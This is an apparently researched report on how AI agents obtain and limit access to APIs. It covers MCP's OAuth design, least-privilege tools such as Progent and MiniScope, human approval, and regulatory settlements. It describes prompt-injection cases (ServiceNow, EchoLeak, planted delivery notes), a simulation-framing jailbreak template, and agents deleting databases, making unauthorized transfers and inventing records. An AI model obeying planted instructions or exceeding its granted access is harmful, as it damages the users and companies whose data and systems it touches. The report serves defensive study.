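| Case | Narrower access that still allows the task | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A credential for the test environment only | Prevented |
| Amazon outage | Reading without deleting while the agent looks for the fault | Prevented, unless the repair itself requires deletion |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | A key for trading but not for transfers, if the exchange offers one | Prevented |
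| ServiceNow | The ticket agent can't recruit the agent that edits records | Much smaller |
| EchoLeak | Copilot searches fewer of the employee's files | Smaller |
| Agent in a loop | None, because the task needs these calls | Untouched |
| Invented records | None, because the task needs permission to write | Untouched |

The three accidents support the view that an agent is just another API client. In each, the agent went beyond its task, so access limited to the task would have stopped it. If deletions really are the largest group of incidents, narrower credentials could prevent a good deal of damage. But the table was drawn up with hindsight. An agent chooses its calls as it works, so the company has to guess in advance what access the task will require. If the guess is too narrow, the agent stops halfway, which is how trial permissions become broad.

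The objection is stronger for the injection cases. At ServiceNow, separating the agents would have removed the tool that copied the ticket, but AppOmni warns that a misled agent could still misuse the tools that remained in its team. Copilot had to read both private files and email from strangers to do its job. Giving it access to fewer files would have made the leak smaller, but to prevent the leak, Microsoft had to control where the data could go or keep the email from influencing the model.

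Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their competition, in which one attack template worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The template presented the conversation to the model as a simulation. They therefore recommend training models to resist such attacks and also designing the whole system so that text from outsiders can't determine which tools an agent calls.

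Asking a person to approve risky calls could help in both kinds of case. Someone at PocketOS would presumably have rejected a request to delete the live database. But an administrator who sees only a request to update a ticket may well approve it, because it looks ordinary without the planted text and the earlier calls.

Approval is also impractical for an agent stuck in a loop. One agent in Cyera's collection made 2.3 million API calls in a weekend while adding information to a dataset, and each was the kind of call its owner had wanted. A cap on calls or spending would have stopped it without anyone reviewing individual requests. A cap doesn't work for invented records, because a single false entry can do harm and the API accepts it like any other. To find it, someone has to compare the record with the source it was supposed to come from.

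## How can a user's authority be passed to an agent safely?

Before a company can limit an agent's access, it has to decide whose authority the agent uses. Suppose order 1002 never arrived, and Tom asks the shop's agent to refund it. The agent has to read the order, read the payment and issue the refund. The shop can let the agent use a service account that all the shop's agents share, give it Tom's own token, or have a token issued to it on Tom's behalf.

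### Three ways to refund order 1002

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. The shop created this one with permission for 200 operations so that the agent could help every department. As with the department's shared API key, the order system doesn't receive Tom's identity, so the refund goes through even if he isn't allowed to issue refunds. The log records only that the service account refunded order 1002. If the refund was fraudulent, the shop has to use other records to find out who was using the agent.

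If the agent uses Tom's own token, the order system applies his limits, such as a restriction to his own region. But the agent can also perform all 40 operations that Tom's job involves, including changing delivery addresses and exporting customer lists. When the agent refunds an order, the log records that Tom did it, so the shop can't tell his mistakes from the agent's. The shop may also have to sign Tom out to cut off the agent.

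The third design is delegation, in which a user gives part of their authority to an agent that acts for them. The token identifies both Tom and the agent and permits only the three operations.

| | Shared service account | Tom's own token | Token issued to the agent for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations the agent can use | 200 | 40 | 3 |
| Whose limits apply | The service account's | Tom's | Tom's and the agent's |
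| Log entry | Service account refunded 1002 | Tom refunded 1002 | Agent, acting for Tom, refunded 1002 |
| Cutting off the agent | Stops it for everyone | May sign Tom out too | Stops only this task |

Running an agent on a service account is often the easiest design, because many companies already run ordinary software that way. But Microsoft (2026) warns that a wrong permission may do more harm with an agent than with a traditional service account, because an agent can work across several systems in one task without a person approving each step.

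### The intersection rule

Ideally, an agent can do only what three sets of permissions have in common:

`agent's access = what the user may do ∩ what the agent is approved for ∩ what the task needs`

Tom may perform 40 operations. The shop has approved the agent for 12 of them, and the refund requires three of those 12. The agent therefore gets only those three, which is 1.5% of the operations the service account would allow.

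The rule matters most when the sets only partly overlap. Suppose the refund is for $300, and only supervisors may refund more than $100. The agent is approved for large refunds because supervisors use it too, and this task needs one, but Tom isn't allowed to issue it. The agent can therefore do only two things, read the order and read the payment, before it has to stop until a supervisor takes over. If the agent had used the service account, Tom could have used it to issue a refund that the shop forbids him to issue himself.

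The rule should cover records as well as operations. Suppose the shop has 200,000 orders, 50,000 of them in Tom's region. The service account allows 40 million combinations of operation and order, and Tom's token allows two million. Cutting Tom's 40 operations to three still leaves 150,000 combinations, while also limiting access to order 1002 leaves three. That last limit usually requires an object-level check, because OAuth scopes seldom name individual records.

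A company can look up the first two sets, but it has to work out the third for each task. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes combining a ceiling for each role, a classifier that infers what the current task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations. The list could address leaks in which each call is allowed on its own. For example, the shop might forbid an agent that has read ten customers' orders from emailing an outside address in the same task. However, the accompanying dataset is synthetic, so it is uncertain how well a classifier would judge what real employees' tasks need.

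Agents don't reliably choose the least privileged option on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

### How an agent gets a token through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth in a way that fits the third design. When Tom first connects his AI app to the shop's MCP server, the connection works as follows under the specification.

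1. **Finding the authorization server.** The app calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points to a file that names its authorization server, the service that signs users in and issues tokens. The refusal should also list the scopes that the request needs. The app records the authorization server's official identifier.
2. **Registering the client.** The app needs an ID that the authorization server accepts. Its developer may have registered it in advance, the app may register itself (dynamic client registration), or it may use the address of a web page that describes it.
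3. **Asking the user.** The app opens Tom's browser at the authorization server, where he signs in and approves the requested access. The request states which MCP server the token is for. It also includes a fingerprint of a random secret that the app has just generated.
4. **Redeeming the code.** The authorization server sends a short-lived code to the app through Tom's browser. If the response identifies its sender, the app checks this against the identifier from step 1. It then submits the code with the secret. The authorization server computes the secret's fingerprint, compares it with the one from step 3, and issues the token if they match.
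5. **Using the token.** The app attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not pass the token on to another service.

Using a secret and its fingerprint this way is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It proves that the program redeeming the code is the one that asked for it. A thief who intercepts the code in step 4 can't use it without the secret, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal the secret. The company that supplied the shop's chat assistant could keep a permanent secret on its own server, but an app on Tom's laptop can't keep one, because anyone with a copy of the app can take it apart and find the secret. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat PKCE as the main protection for such apps.

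Limiting the token to one server protects Tom from the other servers he connects to. Suppose he also uses a parcel-tracking MCP server run by a dishonest operator. The operator receives a token each time Tom's app calls that server. If the shop's server accepted the same token, the operator could read Tom's orders.

If the agent later needs a scope that its token lacks, the MCP server can refuse the request and name the missing scope. The app then returns to the authorization server for a broader token. Tom's agent can therefore start with permission to read orders and request permission to issue refunds only when a task requires it. But under the specification, apps should request their earlier scopes along with the new one, so that they don't lose access they still need. As a result, the token's permissions can only grow as Tom moves between tasks, unless the app starts afresh. And if a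 server doesn't state which scopes a request needs, the app should first ask for every scope the server lists. The server's developer should keep this list short, but doesn't have to.

### From no requirement to the July 2026 revision

MCP began as a way of connecting an AI app to tools on the same computer, where authentication mattered less. Its authors added most of these protections in the following 20 months:

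| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Remote servers need no authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth with PKCE; apps should be able to register themselves |
| June 2025 | Servers state which authorization server they use; tokens are valid for one server only |
| November 2025 | A published description of the app is preferred to self-registration; apps can request further scopes later |
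| July 2026 | Apps check which authorization server replied and don't reuse credentials with another; self-registration is deprecated |

The table draws on Zhou and colleagues for the first three revisions and on the official lists of changes for the last two (Model Context Protocol, 2025; Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The July 2026 revision is current. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that this revision introduces no fundamentally new ideas, since companies that run OAuth have dealt with the same problems for years.

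Authorization is still optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), as both the June 2025 revision and the current text state explicitly. The OAuth rules apply only to servers that support authorization, so a server that answers anyone can comply with MCP. Many of the thousands of open servers that Zhou and colleagues found may be compliant in this way. A company that buys an "MCP-compatible" product still has to ask whether the product checks who is calling it.

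### Why strangers and chains cause new faults

In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an app with the service before anyone connects it, as the supplier of the shop's chat assistant did. Parecki (2025), who works on identity standards at Okta, says this works well when there is one central service, such as Google. The developer knows in advance what the app will call. The software engineer Kenton Varda, quoted by Willison (2025), says a developer can't register an agent with every MCP server it will connect to, because the developer doesn't know which ones those will be. According to Varda, practically nobody had implemented dynamic client registration before MCP required it.

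Any stranger could then register, which let an attacker have users' login codes sent to his own address on most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the request and has the matching secret. Some of the servers also accepted IDs that nobody had registered, so an attacker could make the approval page show a familiar app's name.

MCP now prefers a method that ties an app to a website. The app's ID is a web address, and the page at that address lists the app's name and the places where it may receive codes. The Model Context Protocol proposal for this method requires the authorization server to fetch the page and refuse any destination not listed there. An attacker can't add his own address to a page on someone else's website, but he can publish his own page with a convincing name, so Tom has to look at the domain. Apps on laptops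 are harder to protect because they receive codes at a local address, which another program on the same laptop could use to impersonate them. The specification recommends a warning in that case, but Zhou and colleagues found servers whose approval pages didn't show the destination at all.

Dynamic client registration will remain in use for some time. The Model Context Protocol's list of deprecated features allows its removal no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Authorization servers that don't support the new method will need it until then.

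An agent that uses many servers also deals with many authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick the app into handing over a code that a legitimate one had issued. The July 2026 revision requires apps to check the identifier of the authorization server that sent a response, if the response includes it. This resembles the fix for FAPI, in which the app identifies its token's supplier to the bank. However, authorization servers are only advised to include the identifier, so the protection depends on how many do.

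Different faults arise when sign-ins are chained. Tom's app may sign in to an MCP server that then signs in to GitHub for him. The MCP server has to keep the two OAuth exchanges consistent, and they often involve three or more organisations. Zhou and colleagues found servers that required PKCE in the first exchange but didn't use it in the second, so an authorisation code intercepted in the second was less well protected.

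The MCP server also has to remember which app to return to while Tom signs in at GitHub. Some servers put the app's address in a value that passes through Tom's browser and back. If the server neither protects that value against changes nor checks the address afterwards, an attacker can substitute his own address and receive the code. Ordinary OAuth between one app and one service has only one return address, so there aren't two to mix up.

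Dynamic client registration made such chains more common. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) explains that many developers relied on an authorization server that didn't let apps register themselves. They had to build an intermediary program that let apps register and translated its own tokens into those of the real service. The post calls this "complex, time-consuming, and error-prone".

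Delegation can also be lost when one service calls another. The shop's MCP server is not allowed to pass Tom's token on to the orders API, so it needs a second credential for that API. If that credential is a shared service account, the result is the same as in the first design: the account can use 200 operations, and the log doesn't mention Tom. Either the intersection rule has to hold at every step, or the MCP server has to apply Tom's limits itself.

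According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap of August 2026, authorization is still designed for a person approving access in a browser. But an agent may run overnight in the cloud or pass part of its work to another agent, and MCP does not yet have a standard way for a server to identify the agent and whom it acts for. The roadmap lists creating one as a priority, along with tokens that work only with a key held by the caller, as in FAPI.

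### Consent through the company's identity provider

In the standard flow, Tom and his colleagues each approve every MCP server they use. The shop's security team can't centrally control what they approve, and Tom might connect a personal account to a work tool. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) describes an extension, declared stable in June 2026, that moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their work systems.

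An administrator decides which groups of employees may use which MCP servers. When Tom signs in, the identity provider gives his AI app a signed statement about who he is. The app exchanges the statement for a token from the MCP server's authorization server, without showing Tom an approval page. The administrator also gets a single log of these access decisions. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic has added it to Claude, and several suppliers of MCP servers, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear, have adopted it.

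This should prevent some of the attacks on approval pages. If employees never have to approve a server themselves, the shop can tell them to treat any request to do so as suspicious, and it may be able to block those requests. The arrangement also gives the shop one place to withdraw access when Tom leaves, although tokens already issued may keep working until they expire.

But an administrator's approval covers only the first two sets in the intersection. It reflects Tom's role and the servers approved for his group, but not the refund he wants today. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* presents automatic access on first login as a benefit, which it is for employees. But it can also connect Tom's agent to ten systems when he would have connected only two himself, so an attacker who plants an instruction has more systems to misuse. The shop can limit this risk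 by assigning servers to small groups and making the agent's tools available only when a task needs them.

### Experiments with restricted tools

Most agent software lets the developer choose which tools an agent may use, which is a coarse restriction. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three widely used toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three offered this choice, but by default none checked whether a specific call and the values in it were authorized. An agent with a refund tool could therefore attempt to refund any order, and only the API behind the tool could stop it.

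Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. For Tom's refund, its rules might amount to this:

```
allow read_order    when order = 1002
allow read_payment  when order = 1002
allow issue_refund  when order = 1002 and amount ≤ 40
```

The checker blocks any call that matches no rule. If the order's delivery note tells the agent to email customers' addresses to a stranger, the agent may try, but the checker will block the email because no rule allows it. A language model writes the first rules from Tom's request alone, before the agent has read anything from outsiders. The model can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. A conventional program checks each change, applying it at once if it only removes permissions and requiring approval if it adds any.

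The researchers tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers office work, messaging, banking and travel, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On the Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools that a task didn't seem to need, stopped fewer attacks, and the agents completed fewer tasks with it. If a task needs email, that defence lets the agent write to anyone.

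In these main tests, the researchers approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore can't explain the results, so most of the protection must have come from the rules the model wrote. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could lead the model to loosen its own rules. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks and report that these raised the success rate only marginally. Attacks tailored to a target have much higher success rates, which suggests that stronger attackers might do better.

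GPT-4o is an old model, and Claude Sonnet 4 resists planted instructions better. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it. The absolute drop is smaller than for GPT-4o, but the success rate still fell by more than 90%.

Progent doesn't stop an attack that stays within the rules. If the delivery note leads the agent to refund $40 when the customer is owed $10, Progent allows the refund. It also doesn't stop an agent from giving Tom false information, because that involves no tool call.

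*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with the scopes that services already offer. The researchers used the documentation of ten applications, such as Gmail and Slack, to map which scopes allow which functions. When an agent submits its plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes the plan needs and asks the user to approve any new ones. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. The researchers didn't measure how often attacks succeeded or how often the agent completed its tasks, so MiniScope can't be compared with Progent on either.

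They did show that a calculation is better than asking a language model to pick the scopes. Commercial models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. The researchers also found that six of ChatGPT's and Claude's connections to other services requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 functions when its tools needed 32. It could have changed and deleted emails, although ChatGPT described the connection as read-only. This comparison resembles the IFTTT study on a small scale, but it relied on documented permissions and didn't test live tokens.

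MiniScope can't restrict an agent more precisely than the available scopes do. If a scope allows an agent to send email, the agent can write to anyone. Which scope is "smallest" also depends partly on the definition. MiniScope counts the functions that a scope allows, so a scope that only deletes orders counts as smaller than one that reads both orders and invoices. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best answer. Two scopes may both be enough for a refund while each allows something that the other doesn't.

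CaMeL, a third system from 2025, prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. It derives the plan's steps from the user's request, and later data can fill in values but can't add steps. The plan for Tom's refund would not include sending an email, whatever the delivery note contained. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal structure and reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. It would also suit tasks like Tom's better than open-ended ones, where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

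Newer systems also try to set permissions for each task or step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes PAuth, which derives a task's permissions from the user's own words, and points out that those words can be ambiguous. "Sort out order 1002" might mean a refund, a replacement or an apology. The survey also says the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems. Counting only blocked attacks would favor a system that refuses every call. The survey recommends also measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users.

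### When a person has to approve

Zhu and colleagues describe four common arrangements for when an agent asks the user's permission. Claude asks before every call to a tool that the user has connected through a custom MCP server. OpenAI's Codex asks only before riskier actions, such as using the network. Ready-made connections to services such as Gmail ask once, at the start. People who build their own agents may set them up never to ask.

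In Progent's tests, human approval reduced successful attacks to zero. But the researchers assumed a reviewer who understood security, would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject any malicious address. The result is therefore a best case, and a busy reviewer may let some attacks through.

The known weakness of asking users for approval is that they start to approve requests out of habit. Suppose the agent asks Tom 50 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is harmful. He will see a harmful one about once every 100 working days. By then he will have approved thousands of harmless ones and will probably have stopped reading them. Zhu and colleagues argue that frequent prompts cause such fatigue, but they simulated users and didn't measure fatigue in real ones.

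Progent and MiniScope both reduce the number of approval prompts. On AgentDojo, Progent had to ask the user about only 6% of the changes to its rules, because the rest just removed permissions. MiniScope lets users approve a scope once, for the current session or permanently. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the user's habits. For 500 requests, that is 90 to 300 prompts. A user who chose "Always allow" every time saw only the first few prompts, but after that MiniScope no longer asked about anything the approved scopes covered.

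The shop could instead reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. It might let the agent issue up to 20 refunds a day of $50 or less on its own, and send larger ones to a supervisor. The agent could then wrongly refund at most $1,000 a day without a person's approval. The approval page should show the amount, the order and the account that will receive the money, taken directly from the API request, because a planted instruction that changes the refund can also change a description the agent writes. The supervisor also has to approve outside the chat with the agent, since at ServiceNow an impostor could send the confirmations through the same channel as the instructions.

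## What have regulators and standards bodies required?

Most companies can decide how to protect their APIs, provided they meet a general legal duty to take reasonable care of customer data. TracFone must also follow detailed terms on how its APIs work, which it accepted in July 2024 when it paid $16 million to settle with the FCC over its three breaches. The consent decree binds only TracFone, but it shows what a regulator asks for when it writes rules with APIs in mind.

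### TracFone's terms

An FCC rule from 2007 requires phone companies to take "reasonable measures" against unauthorized access to customer data. The FCC deliberately left the choice of measures to each company. In the decree, the FCC and TracFone agreed on specific measures. TracFone's web applications may not return customer data until they have authenticated the requester and applied authorization measures, and new orders must have unpredictable order numbers.

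The decree covers object-level checks and rate limits without naming them, by requiring TracFone to test for every risk on the OWASP API Security Top 10, where a missing object-level check ranks first. The term on excess fields is weaker. TracFone must review its public APIs to make sure that everything in a response is either necessary for the API's function or "behind authentication protocols". Under that wording, the online shop could still send Maria the fraud score with her order, because she has signed in.

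The terms also require TracFone to accompany each code change with tests that give reasonable confidence that the application will behave as intended with any input, expected or not. Such a test might have caught the update that exposed First American's documents. TracFone may release an urgent security patch first and test it afterwards. If old code can't be tested, the company has up to a year to restructure it.

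TracFone must also keep logs of suspicious activity for at least 12 months, but some known failures lasted much longer. The alleged error at Optus lasted four years, and First American's links were open for at least four and a half years.

The inventory term addresses forgotten APIs most directly. TracFone must record each API's name, version, owner, location, purpose and level of risk, and update the list at least once a year. Under the same rule, the shop might list the purpose of version 1 of its orders API as "serves the old app". Once nobody used the old app, anyone reading the list could see that the API was no longer needed. But the term covers only "known assets", and a forgotten API may be missing from the list for the same reason that nobody maintains it. The decree's required quarterly vulnerability scans could find some of these APIs if the scans also cover systems that aren't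 on the list.

An assessor must judge every year whether TracFone's security programme is good enough. An outside firm must do this at least every second year, and TracFone's own experts may do it in the other years. The security and assessment terms expire in July 2028. TracFone must file compliance reports with the FCC until July 2027, but it may ask the FCC to keep them confidential.

### T-Mobile's broader programme

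The FCC's September 2024 decree with T-Mobile has few terms aimed at APIs, although one of the four breaches behind it exposed about 37 million accounts through an API. T-Mobile paid a $15.75 million penalty and agreed to spend the same amount on security over two years. The FCC expects the required changes to cost far more, probably about ten times the penalty.

The decree requires T-Mobile to divide its network into segments, use phishing-resistant MFA, delete customer data it no longer needs and report regularly to its board on security. These terms address the other three breaches better than the API breach, which came from incorrect permission settings. The decree also requires general risk assessments and a programme for finding vulnerabilities, but it does not specifically require T-Mobile to test an API's permissions before release.

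The two decrees also differ on what happens to systems that a company no longer needs. T-Mobile must take reasonable steps to switch off or remove unneeded "critical assets", while TracFone's inventory term doesn't require it to retire anything. A rule like T-Mobile's probably wouldn't have covered Optus's dormant subdomain, because it applies only to the systems most important to the company's business.

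T-Mobile must also keep a central list of suppliers that handle customers' service data and rank them by risk, based on what each supplier does and which data it can reach. A company that had connected Drift to its customer database could have used such a list to see how much it stood to lose, though the list alone would not have reduced Drift's access.

In its 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to supervise outside apps more closely. It must cut off developers who fail to justify their need for specific user data. This is close to a legal requirement of least privilege, but it applies only to Facebook.

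### New York's settlements with insurers

Since March 2017, a New York regulation has required every financial company supervised by the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) to have policies and controls that protect customer data. It was amended in November 2023. In November 2024, DFS and the state's Attorney General used it, together with other state laws, against GEICO and Travelers. GEICO paid $9.75 million and Travelers $1.55 million, according to Hunton's *NY AG and NYDFS Announce $11.3 Million Data Breach Settlement*.

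Eight more car insurers settled in October 2025. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Superintendent Harris Secures More Than $19 Million From Auto Insurance Companies* (2025) lists penalties ranging from $1.85 million for Hagerty to $3 million for Hartford. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $14.2 Million From Car Insurance Companies* (2025) lists different amounts for the same companies. The two sets of penalties appear to be separate, which would bring the total to about $33 million.

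The attackers had again taken driver's licence numbers from tools that filled in customers' details automatically, and more than 825,000 New Yorkers were affected. The Attorney General's findings repeat much of what happened at GEICO and Optus:

- Farmers suffered three attacks. After the first, it did not identify similar faults in other tools, which attackers then used.
- American Family and Midvale, which settled together, each exposed the data of about 100,000 New Yorkers. They exposed most of these records by mistake after moving from one security system to another. They had not made a full inventory of protected data before the move and did not test the tools properly after it.
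- State Auto had no common tools for detecting excessive requests from one user, or requests from one user through many internet addresses.
- Hagerty noticed unusual activity on its quoting website but did not immediately recognise it as an attack on private data.
- At Infinity, attackers reached the data of about 65,000 people through a public quoting tool and about 180,000 through two password-protected tools for insurance agents, which had no MFA.

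New York's remedies are less technical than TracFone's. All eight insurers must maintain reasonable authentication, monitor for suspicious activity and keep an inventory of the private information they hold. TechTarget reports similar requirements for GEICO and Travelers.

GEICO could have used a data inventory to find every place it kept licence numbers, and then to look for every tool that could return them, including the one for insurance agents. An API inventory like TracFone's would make it easier to find an API with no owner or purpose. A company needs to link the two inventories to know which of its APIs can return which data, but neither set of settlements clearly requires this.

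### The Optus cases

No court has decided whether Optus broke the law in the 2022 breach. Two regulators have each brought a case in Australia's Federal Court, and customers have brought a class action. All three are pending. Sinha (2025), in *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach to be heard*, reports that the judge has set aside eight weeks from 7 June 2027 for the first stage of the trial, unless it can start that April. Maguire (2026), in *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*, reported in April 2026 that a similar trial against the health insurer Medibank would follow shortly after.

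The regulators rely on different laws. The telecommunications regulator, ACMA, alleges that Optus breached the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act by failing to protect the confidentiality of customer information. The privacy regulator, OAIC, alleges that Optus failed to take reasonable steps to protect personal information between 17 October 2019 and 20 September 2022.

The OAIC alleges that Optus committed one contravention for each of about 9.5 million people, with a maximum penalty of A$2.22 million for each. The theoretical total of roughly A$21 trillion doesn't indicate what Optus might pay. The court will decide whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be. Australia raised the maximum to A$50 million in December 2022, but the higher limit doesn't apply to conduct before then.

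A Privacy Commissioner's decision against Optus, published in June 2026, concerns an older matter and has no direct bearing on whether Optus is liable for the API breach. According to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner finds against Optus in White Pages breach*, 41,728 customers who had moved their numbers to Optus asked for an unlisted number but still appeared in the White Pages telephone directory. The Commissioner found that Optus had failed to take reasonable steps to protect their information between October 2015 and September 2019.

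### Did enforcement change anything?

In every settled case, the order came well after the breach had ended:

| Case | Breach ended or fault fixed | Order | Penalty per affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracFone | February 2023 | July 2024 | Unknown, because the FCC redacted the number of customers |
| T-Mobile's API | January 2023 | September 2024 | At most $0.43 |
| GEICO | March 2021 | November 2024 | About $84 |
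| Eight insurers | Not stated | October 2025 | About $40 |
| Optus | September 2022 | Trial from June 2027 | Undecided |

The last column divides the penalty by the number of accounts or New Yorkers affected. The T-Mobile figure is a maximum because it assigns the whole penalty to the API breach, although the decree also settled three other breaches. The figures differ partly because of the data involved, since criminals used the stolen licence numbers for benefit fraud. They also show that a company can't easily predict the cost of a breach from the number of people it affects.

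The companies had usually fixed the immediate fault long before they settled, so the orders did not cause those repairs. Any benefit must come from preventing later breaches, at the same company or at others that take notice. After the TracFone settlement, the FCC's enforcement chief told CyberScoop that API security "should be on the radar of all carriers". No public data shows whether other carriers changed their APIs in response.

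Warnings and investigations have a poor record of preventing breaches in these cases. According to Copeland, GEICO reported a third breach after two earlier ones and an industry-wide warning. In August 2021, the FCC began questioning T-Mobile about an earlier breach. It sent three more letters in 2022 before an attacker started copying data through the API that November. TracFone reported its second and third incidents while the FCC was still investigating the first. However, an investigation doesn't compel a company to make changes, and both phone companies were spending money on repairs at the time. These examples therefore can't show what would have happened without the regulators, or whether binding terms work better.

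The best evidence may exist but not be public. T-Mobile must give the FCC an outside assessor's report on whether it complied with the decree. The assessment covers a year that began in spring 2025, so the FCC may already have the report, but it must keep it confidential as far as the law allows. If T-Mobile disagrees with a finding, it can meet its obligation by explaining its good-faith reasons in writing. It also faces no penalty for a failure that harmed no customers, as long as it fixes the problem within a reasonable time and the assessor verifies the repair. This gives the company a reason to look for faults and disclose them, but it may also leave the FCC unable to impose a penalty until customers are harmed.

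DFS reports that it has reached settlements with 27 companies under its cybersecurity regulation, with more than $144 million in fines. These figures measure how often it enforces the rule, but no study settles whether breaches have become rarer. Researchers could help answer that by using their own details to check whether insurers' quoting tools still return full licence numbers, and by comparing companies in New York with similar ones elsewhere. They wouldn't need to break into anything.

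### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

The FCC's decrees have given some legal force to security guidance from OWASP and NIST, the US government's standards institute. OWASP itself can't order companies to do anything, and private companies are generally free to ignore NIST's guidance.

TracFone's access controls must be consistent with NIST and OWASP standards. If either organization publishes a new standard that applies to TracFone's operations, the company has to update its controls within a reasonable time. T-Mobile's decree defines "reasonable" care partly by industry norms, so T-Mobile's duties may also grow as those norms change. No order requires other phone companies to follow government guidance, but they have a reason to, because the FCC has said that it considers such guidance when it judges whether a company's security was reasonable.

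When Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, announced its case against Optus, it encouraged all organisations to make sure that requests for personal information are authorised, to use several layers of controls so that one failure doesn't expose everything, and to review their systems regularly. These are only recommendations, but an organisation that ignores them may find it harder to argue that it took the reasonable steps Australian privacy law requires.

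Most official work on AI agents is still voluntary. NIST is working on how to identify and authorize agents, OWASP has a list of risks for agentic applications, and national cyber agencies have issued joint guidance. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a warning in October 2026. This advice doesn't compel a company to change how its agents reach customer data. TracFone could be an exception until mid-2028, if it uses agents and a new NIST or OWASP standard covers their access.

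The AI safety legislation that Australia's government plans for 2027 could produce binding rules, but until parliament passes it, the plan binds nobody.

### Old terms applied to new callers

Both FCC decrees predate MCP, which appeared in November 2024, but many of their terms would still apply if TracFone or T-Mobile connected agents to its systems. TracFone's access rules cover "service accounts" and "vendor accounts", so TracFone couldn't exempt an account just because a language model used it. An AI supplier that handled T-Mobile customers' service data would probably belong on T-Mobile's list of suppliers.

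Some terms fit agents badly because they assume a human caller. T-Mobile must use phishing-resistant MFA for "persons" with access to customer data, which leaves open how it should authenticate an agent. TracFone must verify the identity of each employee who opens a customer's account. If an employee's agent used a shared service account, the system would verify the account but not the employee, so the company would have to identify the employee elsewhere to meet the rule's purpose.

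Prompt injection is harder to guard against. TracFone has to check and clean the input to its web applications to protect against "potential known attack methods", and the decree's examples are older attacks, such as database injection. Planted instructions are also a known attack, but a filter can't remove every instruction from a delivery note, because a customer may need to ask the courier to leave the parcel with a neighbour. If the shop put an agent behind its website under these terms, it could filter the notes and still not be sure that the model would ignore a malicious one.

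The testing term is similarly hard to apply to an agent. Developers can test an orders endpoint with valid, invalid and missing credentials, and it should respond to each the same way every time, but an agent may make different calls when it repeats the same task. Tests can show how often the agent misbehaves in situations the testers thought of, but they give less confidence about how it will handle unexpected input. The shop could get closer to the standard by testing the limits placed on the agent, such as a refund cap, because ordinary code enforces them.

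The orders also made the company that held the data responsible for reporting a breach. DFS faulted Farmers and Infinity for reporting their breaches late. When someone else's agent causes a breach, the agent's operator may be the only one who knows about it, as OpenAI apparently was in the Medicare case. None of these settlements would have required such an operator to report sooner.

The most detailed rules for how agents obtain access come from the MCP specification, which is a technical standard with no legal force of its own. The table compares it, and the other measures for agents, with the API requirements:

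| Failure | Requirement for APIs | Counterpart for agents | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authentication | TracFone may not return customer data to unauthenticated callers | MCP sets out how to use OAuth but leaves authorization optional | An MCP server open to anyone can still comply |
| Missing object-level check | TracFone must test for the OWASP API risks | MCP leaves this check to the server or the API behind it | A shared credential can hide which user is asking |
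| Too many fields | TracFone must review API responses | No equivalent review in MCP | The model may receive data that the task doesn't need |
| Over-permissive access | Facebook must cut off developers who can't justify their need for data | MCP apps can request further scopes when a task needs them | Nothing requires access to shrink after the task |
| Forgotten API | TracFone must list each known API's owner and purpose | The MCP registry lists servers but not their tool definitions | Unlisted servers and changed tools can go unnoticed |
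| Weak or stolen credentials | TracFone must disable default credentials and store keys securely | MCP tokens work with one server only | A thief can still use a stolen token at that server |
| Late detection | TracFone must monitor activity and keep logs for a year | MCP plans a standard way to identify an agent and its user | Logs may not separate the agent's actions from the user's |
| Planted instructions | TracFone must clean input against known attacks | Voluntary guidance | No dependable way to clean ordinary text |
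| Intrusion by another company's agent | The company that held the data must report the breach | Australia plans legislation for 2027 | These orders put no reporting duty on the agent's operator |
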